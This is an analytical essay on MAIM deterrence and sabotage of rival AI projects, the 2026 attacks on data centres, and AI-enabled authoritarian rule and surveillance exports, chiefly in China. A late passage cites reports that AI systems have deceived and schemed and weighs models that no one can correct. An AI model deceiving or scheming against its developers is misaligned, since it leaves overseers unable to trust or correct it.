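Suppose a state gains *V* if its AI project succeeds, loses *C* if a rival stops it, and gets nothing if it never starts. If the chance of success is *p*, racing beats abstaining when *pV* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*V* + *C*). To deter the state, the threat of sabotage has to push *p* below that threshold.

| Cost of being stopped (*C*) | Racing pays above this chance of success, if *V* is 100 | The same, if *V* is 200 |
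|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 50% | 33% |
| 400 | 80% | 67% |

A loss of 400 might represent nuclear retaliation, and a loss of 10 the end of a research programme. The smaller loss underlies an objection by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute. They argued in 2025 that a state which halts its AI development to avoid sabotage bears "essentially the same costs" as one that suffers it, since both lose the programme. If so, a state has little to lose by racing. Even if saboteurs stopped it four times in five, it would gain an average of 12 (0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10).

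Deterrence is harder still when a state fears that its rival will cheat and come to dominate it if it holds back. If that danger amounts to an expected loss of 100, and only winning the race would remove it, then success is worth 200 instead of 100. As the right-hand column of the table shows, with a loss of 400, racing is then worthwhile once the chance of success is above 67 per cent. Verification would help by reducing this fear.

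Hendrycks and Khoja answer the RAND objection by saying that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and its rivals would learn what it intended. They also doubt that any state would race at all costs if it expected such a strong response.

The first part of this answer is reasonable, but it aims only to delay a rival's AI project, while the original proposal aimed to deter it. The second part works by raising *C*, and the surest way to do that is to threaten something other than the AI project. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the state suffer even if the action succeeds. Strategists often consider punishment the less stable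 of the two. MAIM begins as denial, and Abecassis thinks it would have to become punishment to outweigh a prize as large as world domination.

A better answer to RAND is that a state whose data centres are destroyed also loses the services they provide to banks and hospitals, which it would keep if it gave up only fully automated research. The loss from being stopped is therefore probably well above 10. But even at 100, a government that thought its project had a better than even chance would still race.

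### Knowing when to strike

To sabotage the right project at the right time, a state has to know how far its rival has got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could know this about each other. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and is far harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

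Arnold sees further difficulties. Progress may come in bursts, and it may come from many laboratories, some with several sites. Spies who can watch a project closely can probably also steal from it, so the other side may see monitoring as an attempt to win the race.

An error in either direction could be disastrous. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and prompt an unnecessary attack. Or they might miss a new design that gave China a decisive lead. Each government would know that the other might attack on poor evidence, and so would have a reason to attack first.

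Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They're right that governments would be frightened and badly informed either way. But a doctrine like MAIM affects how a government responds to an alarming report that may be wrong, because a government that has publicly promised to disable dangerous projects will find it harder to wait for better information.

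Their remedy is transparency, which they expect states to accept under the threat of sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs to see its rival's projects to make a well-aimed threat but hopes to see them by making the threat. Inspection might not settle much either. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could estimate the company's acceleration only within a wide range, and a Chinese intelligence officer would have much less to go on. The reply shows that the race is dangerous without MAIM but gives little reason to think MAIM's attacks would hit the right targets.

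### Could the saboteur be deterred?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work, including a clear trigger, and find that MAIM doesn't clearly meet any of them. One condition is attribution: a state under nuclear attack can see where the missiles came from, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn who was responsible. Another is reliable retaliation, which MAIM may lack because nobody knows whether an attack on an AI project would succeed.

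Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM needs neither attribution nor retaliation. Sabotage can ruin a training run whether or not its owner knows who did it, and the saboteur isn't retaliating for an earlier attack. This is a good reply as far as the sabotage itself is concerned.

Untraceable sabotage doesn't work for the escalation ladder, though. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that states can use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If an American company's training run fails and nobody knows whether the cause was China, Russia or a faulty cable, the failure doesn't work as a warning. If the US government guesses wrong, it may retaliate against a country that did nothing.

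A more serious objection, from Wildeford and Delaney, is that the victim's own threats may deter the saboteur. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Suppose they rate the harm from American superintelligence at 200 and the harm from nuclear war at 2,000. If sabotage has an even chance of preventing American superintelligence, it is worth 100 to them, so they should attack only if they think the chance of causing a nuclear war is below 5 per cent.

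Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American threat, but to show that vague warnings can deter. They note that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But if nuclear threats have protected the grid, they might also protect data centres, which would make a Chinese threat to sabotage those data centres hard to believe. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Attacking only the few largest data centres would require far less, but an American president would be most likely to defend those.

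### Red lines and speed

A red line is an act that a state has warned will bring a response. Hendrycks has suggested drawing one at the use of thousands of AIs for fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. If those AIs went from useful research to a decisive weapon in days or weeks, a foreign government would have no time to notice and respond.

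Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger case on speed so far. They say most projections put the step from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, and events since then give some support to the slower end of that range. Anthropic's progress has sped up, but its rivals have had a year to watch it happen. If the acceleration compounds, the last stage could still be much shorter.

Slow progress, however, allows the "salami slicing" that Abecassis warns of, in which a state approaches the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Each new model takes over a little more of the research, so it would be hard to name the month in the past year when China should have objected to Anthropic's work. Moving the line earlier is not easy either, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research as well.

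Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines can be vague and still work, as laws do when they require people to be "reasonable". But a court can decide afterwards what was reasonable, and no court has that authority over the United States and China. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a better example. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew there would be no response. Vague red lines can likewise make a state more cautious, but they are much less likely to make it stop just short of the point where its rival would attack.

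Even a well-timed attack might only slow a project down. If saboteurs spoil a training run, the developer can resume from an earlier saved version of the model. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In war games about AI, the American and Chinese sides have often sabotaged each other's projects, and both have carried on more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja count such a delay as a success, which it may be if governments use the time. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Those are easier to monitor, but states would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

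### Data centres under attack in 2026

States have begun attacking data centres. In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres owned by Yandex, often described as Russia's Google, and then one owned by the bank Sberbank. The attacks appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. The Yandex sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers. Neither company has said whether the attacks damaged any supercomputers, but sanctions would make the American chips in them hard to replace.

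Hendrycks and his co-authors were right that data centres are vulnerable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin explains that they are big, can't move, and take a lot of money and labour to rebuild. Ukraine's strikes also show that a nuclear arsenal doesn't always protect them, since Russia has thousands of warheads and Ukraine has none. But the two countries had been at war for more than four years and had already attacked each other's refineries and power stations. China would be making a very different decision if it struck a data centre in Virginia in peacetime.

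Neither campaign's purpose was much like MAIM's. Ukraine says it was responding to Russian attacks on its own data sites, and Russia wasn't about to build superintelligence. Sberbank estimates that Russian developers are up to nine months behind the American and Chinese leaders, while a Kremlin-aligned university puts the gap at as much as three to five years. The results in the Gulf also fit Abecassis's expectation of delay. Amazon said in September that it couldn't restore data held only at two of the damaged sites, but most of its customers had resumed work in other regions.

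Iran has also used threats. In October the head of its Supreme National Security Council threatened to attack cables, data centres and AI facilities in the region if the war escalated sharply again, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Stephen reports in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Iran has also warned it could target American AI infrastructure and cause an economic crisis worse than that of 1929. Iran is using these threats as leverage in a war about other things, but they may still affect where companies build. The Emirates are reportedly reviewing their plans for Stargate UAE, a huge AI campus that Iran has explicitly threatened.

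Governments are responding by protecting their data centres, which is a problem for MAIM. A decree that Vladimir Putin issued in August allows the Russian state to take over the administration of poorly protected facilities, and after the October strikes Russia's digital ministry was discussing defences with the military. Some of MAIM's critics want the United States to protect its AI infrastructure too. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making this infrastructure more resilient. Mazarr proposes dispersing, concealing and defending it, and having the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Protection against Iranian drones may do little against Chinese missiles, but if owners go on to build underground or spread their computing over many sites,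 the projects will lose the vulnerability that MAIM relies on.

### Do Chinese strategists reason this way?

Chinese strategists show little sign of thinking in terms of MAIM. According to Mazarr, most reports on official views in China agree that experts there don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model and open-source models win China influence abroad. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there.

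This evidence comes secondhand, from Western analysts, and opinions could change. Delaney wrote in December 2025, before METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic. China could also prepare for sabotage without adopting any theory of it. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and plan cyberattacks against it. A government that came to fear American superintelligence might therefore already have some of the tools for sabotage.

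Delaney estimates about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will describe what actually happens, a figure he gets by multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war.

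The 70 per cent looks high given what Mazarr reports, although Delaney expects Chinese awareness to grow. Delaney's first two figures together give a 42 per cent chance of damaging Chinese attacks. That includes a chance of about 17 per cent that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. On these numbers, sabotage would lead to an unresolved confrontation between two nuclear powers twice for every three times it led to American restraint.

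## Does AI make authoritarian rule more durable?

Deterrence and sabotage might stop one state from dominating the others, but they would not protect people whose own government uses AI against them. Whether AI would keep such a government in power longer depends on what usually brings dictatorships down and how much of that AI can prevent.

### What limits a dictator

Dictators need many helpers. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and perhaps 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 people. Censors, guards and soldiers also have to show up and obey orders. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the armed police and soldiers waiting for them did not shoot. Two years later in Moscow, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup, and the coup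 collapsed.

Dictators usually face more danger from regime insiders than from popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

Dictators also struggle to get accurate information, because frightened people hide their opinions and officials report what their superiors want to hear. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain based on the inflated figures, and tens of millions of people starved. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, the ruler of Romania, called a rally in Bucharest to show that he was popular, but the crowd booed him, and a firing squad executed him four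 days later.

### Amodei's four tools

Amodei describes four ways AI could loosen these limits. The first is fully autonomous weapons. He imagines millions or even billions of armed drones that could defeat an army or follow every citizen. In Leipzig, such drones would have fired if their operator had told them to.

The second is surveillance. Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could break into any computer system and make sense of all the messages it found. A government could then list everyone who disagreed with it, including people who had never said so. The list would serve the same purpose as the Stasi's informers, and if it were accurate, the ruler would also learn what people really thought.

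Amodei's third tool is propaganda. Some people already form intense attachments to chatbots or develop delusions while using them, and he expects that an AI agent that had interacted with someone for years could shape all of their opinions. The fourth is strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman. This advice could help a ruler use the other three tools most effectively.

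Autonomous weapons would change authoritarian rule more than AI surveillance or propaganda would. Surveillance and propaganda extend what dictators already do, but autonomous weapons could replace the people whose refusal to follow orders has ended dictatorships. A ruler with a drone army would still depend on the few people who could give it orders, and each of them would be more dangerous than a general whose troops might disobey. Svolik's figures suggest that insiders like these threaten dictators more than crowds do. In 1979, for example, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner.

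*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) identifies four features of AI systems that strengthen authoritarian governments: they take in huge amounts of data, reach conclusions by methods nobody can inspect, automate decisions and operate without human involvement. The last matters most to Amodei's argument, but it has the least evidence from China so far.

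### Face recognition and unrest in China

The best statistical evidence on AI and repression comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI.

They first tested whether unrest led police to buy face recognition. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly increased before the unrest. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. The technology seems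 to have reduced the number of people the state needed on the street.

Finding out whether face recognition prevented unrest was harder. Police buy the most of it where unrest is common, so simply comparing places might make the technology appear to cause protests. The economists avoided this problem by using the weather. On days when there is unrest somewhere in China, local weather such as thunder helps predict whether it will also break out in a given prefecture. They checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI.

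An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by a quarter, and an extra standard deviation of AI and cameras combined reduced it by half. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no difference, so it is less likely that the results arose simply because well-run places had both more technology and less unrest.

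Repression also helped the companies. After winning a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products over two years, a 49 per cent increase. Some of these products were for commercial customers, and the companies became more likely to export. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and innovation can strengthen each other, at least in face recognition, where police data help companies improve their products.

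The study can't rule out that some unmeasured difference between prefectures explains part of the result, because police purchases, unlike the weather, are a matter of choice. In the simplest version of the analysis, the effect of AI without cameras is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a loose standard, though the evidence is stronger when the economists allow for population. Most of these protests also did not threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Beraja and colleagues say they don't believe that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

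A technology that prevented only uprisings would deal with a minority of the dangers in Svolik's count. It might help more than that share suggests, because insiders often act once protests are under way. Egypt's generals, for example, pushed out Hosni Mubarak in February 2011 after 18 days of mass protest.

### Language models in censorship, courts and prisons

Face recognition identifies people, but somebody still has to read what they write and decide what to do about them. Language models could take over much of that work. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, used company filings, official announcements, procurement documents and job advertisements to examine how far this had gone in China.

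The use of AI for political control is most advanced in censorship. AI scans posts and deletes banned material within seconds, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller companies, which must by law police their users. A Chinese national standard also requires developers to build censorship into their AI models. They must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal or undesirable", and test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk.

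Companies still employ human censors, however. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 advertisements for these jobs and found that censorship still required people to interpret satire, coded language and changes in what is politically sensitive. They expect better AI to reduce this need.

Police in many Chinese cities use a "City Brain", which combines cameras, sensors and official records. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's system had matched a man in the street to a known fugitive and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Hangzhou added a DeepSeek language model to its City Brain in February 2025, and many police departments announced similar projects that year. Ryan and colleagues judge that generative AI is still at a fairly early stage in these systems.

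Shanghai's prosecutors use AI that reviews evidence and recommends sentences. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the model recommends prosecution, or to seek probation when it recommends prison, has to explain why and submit a form for approval. Defence lawyers can't examine the model behind the recommendations. The system makes leniency more conspicuous and more trouble, which could have much the same effect as what Amodei worries about, AI replacing officials who might refuse an order. The change may be small in practice, since Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

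Some of these systems do not work as advertised. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of the capabilities may be marketing. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 showed cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even core motivation. A camera can estimate a pulse from slight changes in skin colour, but there is no known way to measure a motive. A prison in Guangzhou has used a roll-call system that flags prisoners whose faces supposedly show anger, which affects those prisoners even if the system is often wrong.

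Procurement records are better evidence than vendors' sales claims, though they show what an agency wanted, not whether it got it to work. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study in which the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research group, examined more than 300,000 of these records. The study covers surveillance projects in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong.

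| Tool | In use in China | On trial, or claimed by vendors | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Face recognition, phone tracking, combined police databases | Language models that assess risk, cameras that read emotions | A list of everyone who privately disagrees with the government |
| Censorship and propaganda | Automatic deletion with human reviewers, feeds that promote approved content | Monitoring of opinion in minority languages | Personal AI agents that shape a user's beliefs over years |
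| Courts | Review of evidence, recommended sentences | AI-assisted drafting of judgments | Trials with no independent human judgement |
| Force | Police drones that watch and patrol | More automatic enforcement of minor rules | Armed swarms that replace soldiers |
| Strategic advice | No public evidence of a decisive role | Language models that help direct police | A "virtual Bismarck" |

The demand for surveillance is greatest in some of the places where AI is weakest. A Chinese law that took effect in 2026 forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce a law this broad. But Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models were not good enough at languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan to monitor them effectively, because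 there was little money in supporting those languages. The Chinese state is funding models that can monitor them effectively.

Security agencies may also use foreign models. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's September announcement that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, based in China and aligned with its government, that was misusing Claude. A ruler may therefore not need a domestic frontier model to benefit from frontier AI.

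### The calibration dilemma

Finding opponents before they act is harder than recognising a fugitive, because a government has to predict what people will do. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that this leaves rulers with a "calibration dilemma". Any system that makes these predictions needs a threshold for treating someone as a threat. The police will harass many harmless people and may provoke a backlash if the threshold is low, but they will miss real opponents if it is high.

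The problem is serious because real opponents are rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are organising against the government. Even a system that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 99,990 people who have done nothing, along with 990 organisers. Only about one flagged person in 100 would be an organiser.

| System | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Others wrongly flagged | Organisers among those flagged |
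|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 990 | 10 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 700 | 300 | 9,999 | 7% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 990 | 10 | about 1,000 | 50% |

The stricter system in the second row spares about 90,000 people but leaves 300 organisers free. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two systems, tightening control at sensitive moments and loosening it after a backlash, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Local officials worsen the problem by manipulating the figures Beijing uses to judge them.

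Their main example is the end of China's "zero-Covid" policy. For almost three years, officials used lockdowns and digital health codes to confine huge numbers of healthy people to contain a few infected ones. In November 2022, protesters across the country held up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions. This was a backlash against restrictions that were too broad, but they were meant to stop a virus and affected nearly everyone, whereas a hunt for dissidents could affect far fewer people.

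### Do false alarms matter to a ruler?

History suggests that a ruler can wrongly treat huge numbers of people as threats and stay in power. In 1937 Stalin's secret police gave each Soviet region quotas of people to shoot or send to camps. They executed nearly 700,000 people in two years, most of them innocent, and Stalin stayed in power until he died in 1953. In Xinjiang, early versions of a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform wrongly classified some people as high-risk, according to Ryan and colleagues, and police had orders to obey it without question, but no successful uprising followed.

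The backlash depends heavily on who suffers from the mistakes. The lockdowns angered people in Shanghai and Beijing who had never expected trouble with the police, while most of the people wrongly flagged in Xinjiang belonged to a minority that the rest of the country had little contact with. A government that can confine its errors to an unpopular group may face less backlash than the calibration dilemma suggests.

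False alarms also burden the state less if they lead to a visit instead of an arrest. China has roughly two million police officers, or about 14,000 for a city of 10 million. If checking each person flagged by the first system took one officer one day, the city's whole force could check all 100,980 people in a little over a week. That would be very disruptive but possible, and a polite visit might keep many harmless people quiet for years.

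Fear of surveillance can deter people even if its predictions are poor. In the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, Anastasopoulos calls this the "panopticon bluff", after an imagined prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. He and Lian argue that people will be less afraid once they understand how to evade the technology. In 2022, however, the police found and visited even some protesters who had covered their faces. The threat was not entirely a bluff, although it hadn't prevented the protests.

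Better models could reduce both kinds of error. The system in the third row of the table catches as many organisers as the one in the first row but raises only about 1,000 false alarms. A ruler could achieve this by using the crude system first and then having a language model read the messages of everyone it flagged. If that second check wrongly kept only one harmless person in 100, it would cut 99,990 false alarms to about 1,000, though it would probably lose a few organisers too. An error rate a hundred times lower would greatly weaken Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument, even though they are right that no update will remove every error, because a ruler doesn't need a perfect system.

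The errors may not fall so far, for two reasons. First, successful revolutions are rare, so developers have few examples to train on. They have to use police records, which show whom the police arrested, not who would have rebelled. Second, some protests have no organisers to find. The blank-paper protests began after an apartment fire in Urumqi killed ten people, and many of those who joined may not have planned to protest a week earlier. A system can't detect an intention before anyone has formed it, although it could help police break up a crowd soon after it gathers.

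### What rulers learn from their own machines

Even accurate surveillance may leave a ruler misinformed. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022) that machine learning can reinforce an autocrat's own assumptions. Democratic governments get unwelcome corrections from elections and the press. An autocrat who has suppressed these may rely on AI to tell him what people think, but the data will reflect the fear and prejudice his rule has produced.

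Suppose police believe that people who pray regularly are dangerous, so they watch them more closely and detain more of them. Developers then train a model on the detentions. The model gives people who pray a high risk score, the police detain still more of them, and the new detentions look like proof that the score was right. No one learns whether those people were a threat. The police could correct the error only by leaving some high-scoring people alone and seeing what they did, and few police chiefs would be willing to try that.

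Suppressing protests can also deprive a government of useful information. Beraja and colleagues note that some scholars think press reports of local unrest help Beijing discover what local officials are hiding. If AI prevents a protest about a factory polluting a river, the pollution may continue until the problem is much larger.

However, AI could make it harder for officials to tell some lies. Software analysing satellite images would have exposed the false harvest reports of 1958 within weeks. A ruler could also have a model read millions of complaints without relying on layers of nervous officials to pass them on. But both he and the people who built the model would have to want the truth, and engineers who fear for their jobs might train it to flatter him.

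Rulers also do not have a monopoly on persuasive AI. China's Ministry of State Security has warned that cheap, convincing, human-sounding text could threaten the Communist Party's leadership (Cowhig 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). By the middle of the year, more than 500 million people in China had used AI applications. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND study (Mei 2026), finds that China may create new vulnerabilities as it builds AI into policing to eliminate old ones.

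In the short run, these problems seem smaller than the benefits to the ruler. A government can badly misjudge what its people want and still arrest the ones who complain. The Chinese evidence suggests that AI already helps police suppress local unrest with fewer officers, and language models will probably help them more as they improve. There is much less evidence that AI protects rulers from coups or their own bad decisions, which have brought down many governments that were not threatened by protests.

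### Could a dictatorship become permanent?

The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether technology could make totalitarian rule permanent long before today's AI. Totalitarian governments try to control nearly every part of life. Caplan observed on Econlib (2005) that the main ones did not last long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than 13 years before it lost the war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China under Deng Xiaoping let people live fairly normal lives again after Mao died. Caplan wanted to know whether their collapse or softening was inevitable or just luck.

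Caplan argued that a totalitarian state lasts only if each new leader is as committed as the last. A state that competes with freer countries has to let its future leaders learn from them to avoid falling dangerously far behind, but what they learn may weaken their commitment. He therefore thought the greatest technological danger was anything that solved this succession problem, and the greatest political danger was a move towards world government, which would leave no freer country to compete with.

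North Korea shows that succession does not always soften a regime. Power has passed from grandfather to father to son, and the country remains among the most repressive in the world. North Korea also fits the other half of Caplan's argument, because the isolation that protects the ruling family has kept the country poor.

In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both figures are little more than informed guesses, since nobody has experience of such a government.

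AI could make a dictatorship much more durable without making it permanent. Suppose a dictatorship has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, which gives it a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. If AI halved the yearly risk, that chance would rise to 61 per cent, which would be terrible for the people living under it. But its chance of lasting 1,000 years would still be only about one in 23,000. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be below 0.07 per cent. To get the risk that low, AI would have to remove almost every cause of collapse, including coups, lost wars and foolish rulers.

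AI might make authoritarian rule more durable by solving Caplan's succession problem. A ruler could use it to test the loyalty of possible heirs, or leave a drone army controlled by a model trained to enforce his wishes after his death. AI could also make isolation less harmful to the state. If AI did most of the research, the state would need fewer scientists who had studied abroad, and *AI-tocracy* suggests that spending on repression can sometimes fund innovation.

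However, a model that outlives its ruler has to keep working. If rival states keep improving their AI, it will need updates to avoid becoming obsolete, and whoever updates it could change whom it obeys. If nobody can change it, nobody can correct its mistakes either. Amodei himself writes earlier in the essay that AI systems are unpredictable and difficult to control, and that developers have already seen them deceive and scheme. A dictator would face the same problems as Anthropic, and his employees would be more afraid to report them.

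A state would face the least pressure to update its AI if it had no serious rivals, so permanent rule depends heavily on a lasting lead in AI. Amodei's other possibility, several evenly matched dictatorships, would preserve the pressure to improve weapons but might remove the freer countries whose influence Caplan was counting on. On present evidence, it is reasonable to fear that AI could keep a dictatorship in power for decades longer. To make his rule permanent, a dictator would also need AI that stayed loyal through every update and a world in which no free country could compete with him.

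## Does AI spread authoritarian methods abroad?

A dictatorship faces less pressure if fewer free countries compete with it. A leading state could use AI to spread its way of governing without conquering other countries. It could sell surveillance systems to foreign police forces, and its AI models could carry its censorship to users abroad. Its officials and companies could help write the technical standards and international rules that other governments follow. Most of the evidence is about China, and it is much stronger for surveillance cameras than for technical standards.

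### Who buys surveillance AI?

The best-known count of countries using AI surveillance is Feldstein's 2019 index, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*. It covers 176 countries and found that at least 75 used AI for surveillance, such as face recognition or "smart city" platforms like China's City Brain. *At least 75 countries use AI surveillance technology, report finds*, a dig.watch summary, says Chinese companies supplied 63 of these countries and American companies such as IBM, Palantir and Cisco supplied 32, so at least 20 countries must have bought from both. *Watching the Watchers*, another summary of the index, lists the United States, Germany and Britain as users, along with absolute dictatorships.

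The index counts countries, so a country with face recognition at one airport can count as much as a country with cameras on every street. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, objected that the index misjudged how much more of this technology China uses than Western democracies do. Feldstein revised parts of the index in response.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues, the economists who studied face recognition and unrest in China, later measured international trade in AI in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025). They started from Feldstein's sources, searched company websites and the press for more deals, and had people check each one. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with China as the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215. China had the most smart-city deals, with 158, followed by Germany with 124.

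China exports a great deal of everything, so the study compared these deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. Relative to that trade, China was 47 percentage points more likely than other exporters to sell surveillance AI to any given country. In a similar comparison, it was 22 points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales did not favor autocracies and weak democracies in this way, and neither did Chinese sales of any other advanced technology.

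In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, an autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. Its purchases did not rise before the unrest or in the two years after. Mature democracies did not buy more during unrest. The autocracies and weak democracies that did also tended to buy more Chinese weapons in the same years, which suggests that they wanted the technology for control and not just for managing traffic.

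### Do the exports weaken democracy?

Beraja and colleagues also looked at the quality of elections, including whether the opposition could run and whether the media were biased. Among autocracies and weak democracies, election quality declined more between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest.

This doesn't show that the technology caused the decline. A president consolidating power may buy cameras and harass the opposition as parts of the same plan, and Beraja and colleagues suggest reading the two as joint outcomes. Purchases of American surveillance AI during unrest were associated with a similar decline, though the estimate is less precise. This is consistent with the buyer's intentions mattering more than the seller's nationality.

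They also found that only 1 of the 21 heavier importers among these countries became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 lighter importers. If the imports had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this big nearly one time in five. The study is good evidence that governments in trouble want surveillance AI and that China sells it to them, but it does little to show that these countries would have become democracies without it.

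### Would they have bought it anyway?

Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, found that countries are more likely to adopt Chinese surveillance platforms if they matter strategically to China or have high crime rates, which is evidence that both supply and demand play a role. Jili (2026), in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, argues that most governments don't want to align strictly with either Washington or Beijing, and that Chinese products are one part of a much wider market in intrusive technology.

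In Uganda, imported surveillance technology helped a government that had long been arresting its opponents. The police bought a camera network from Huawei for $126 million, citing a wave of murders and kidnappings. In November 2020, after protests over the arrest of the opposition candidate Bobi Wine, they used the network to track down participants.

A government that couldn't buy surveillance AI from China could buy it elsewhere. Autocracies and weak democracies in the trade study averaged 8.5 surveillance AI deals each, only 2.2 of them with Chinese suppliers. An Israeli company has sold investigative software to Brazil's federal police, and in 2015 the French company Morpho won a contract to supply face recognition to the police in Shanghai. Three of the 23 American companies in the study have published limits on such sales, but China's sales already tilted towards autocracies before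 any of the three did so.

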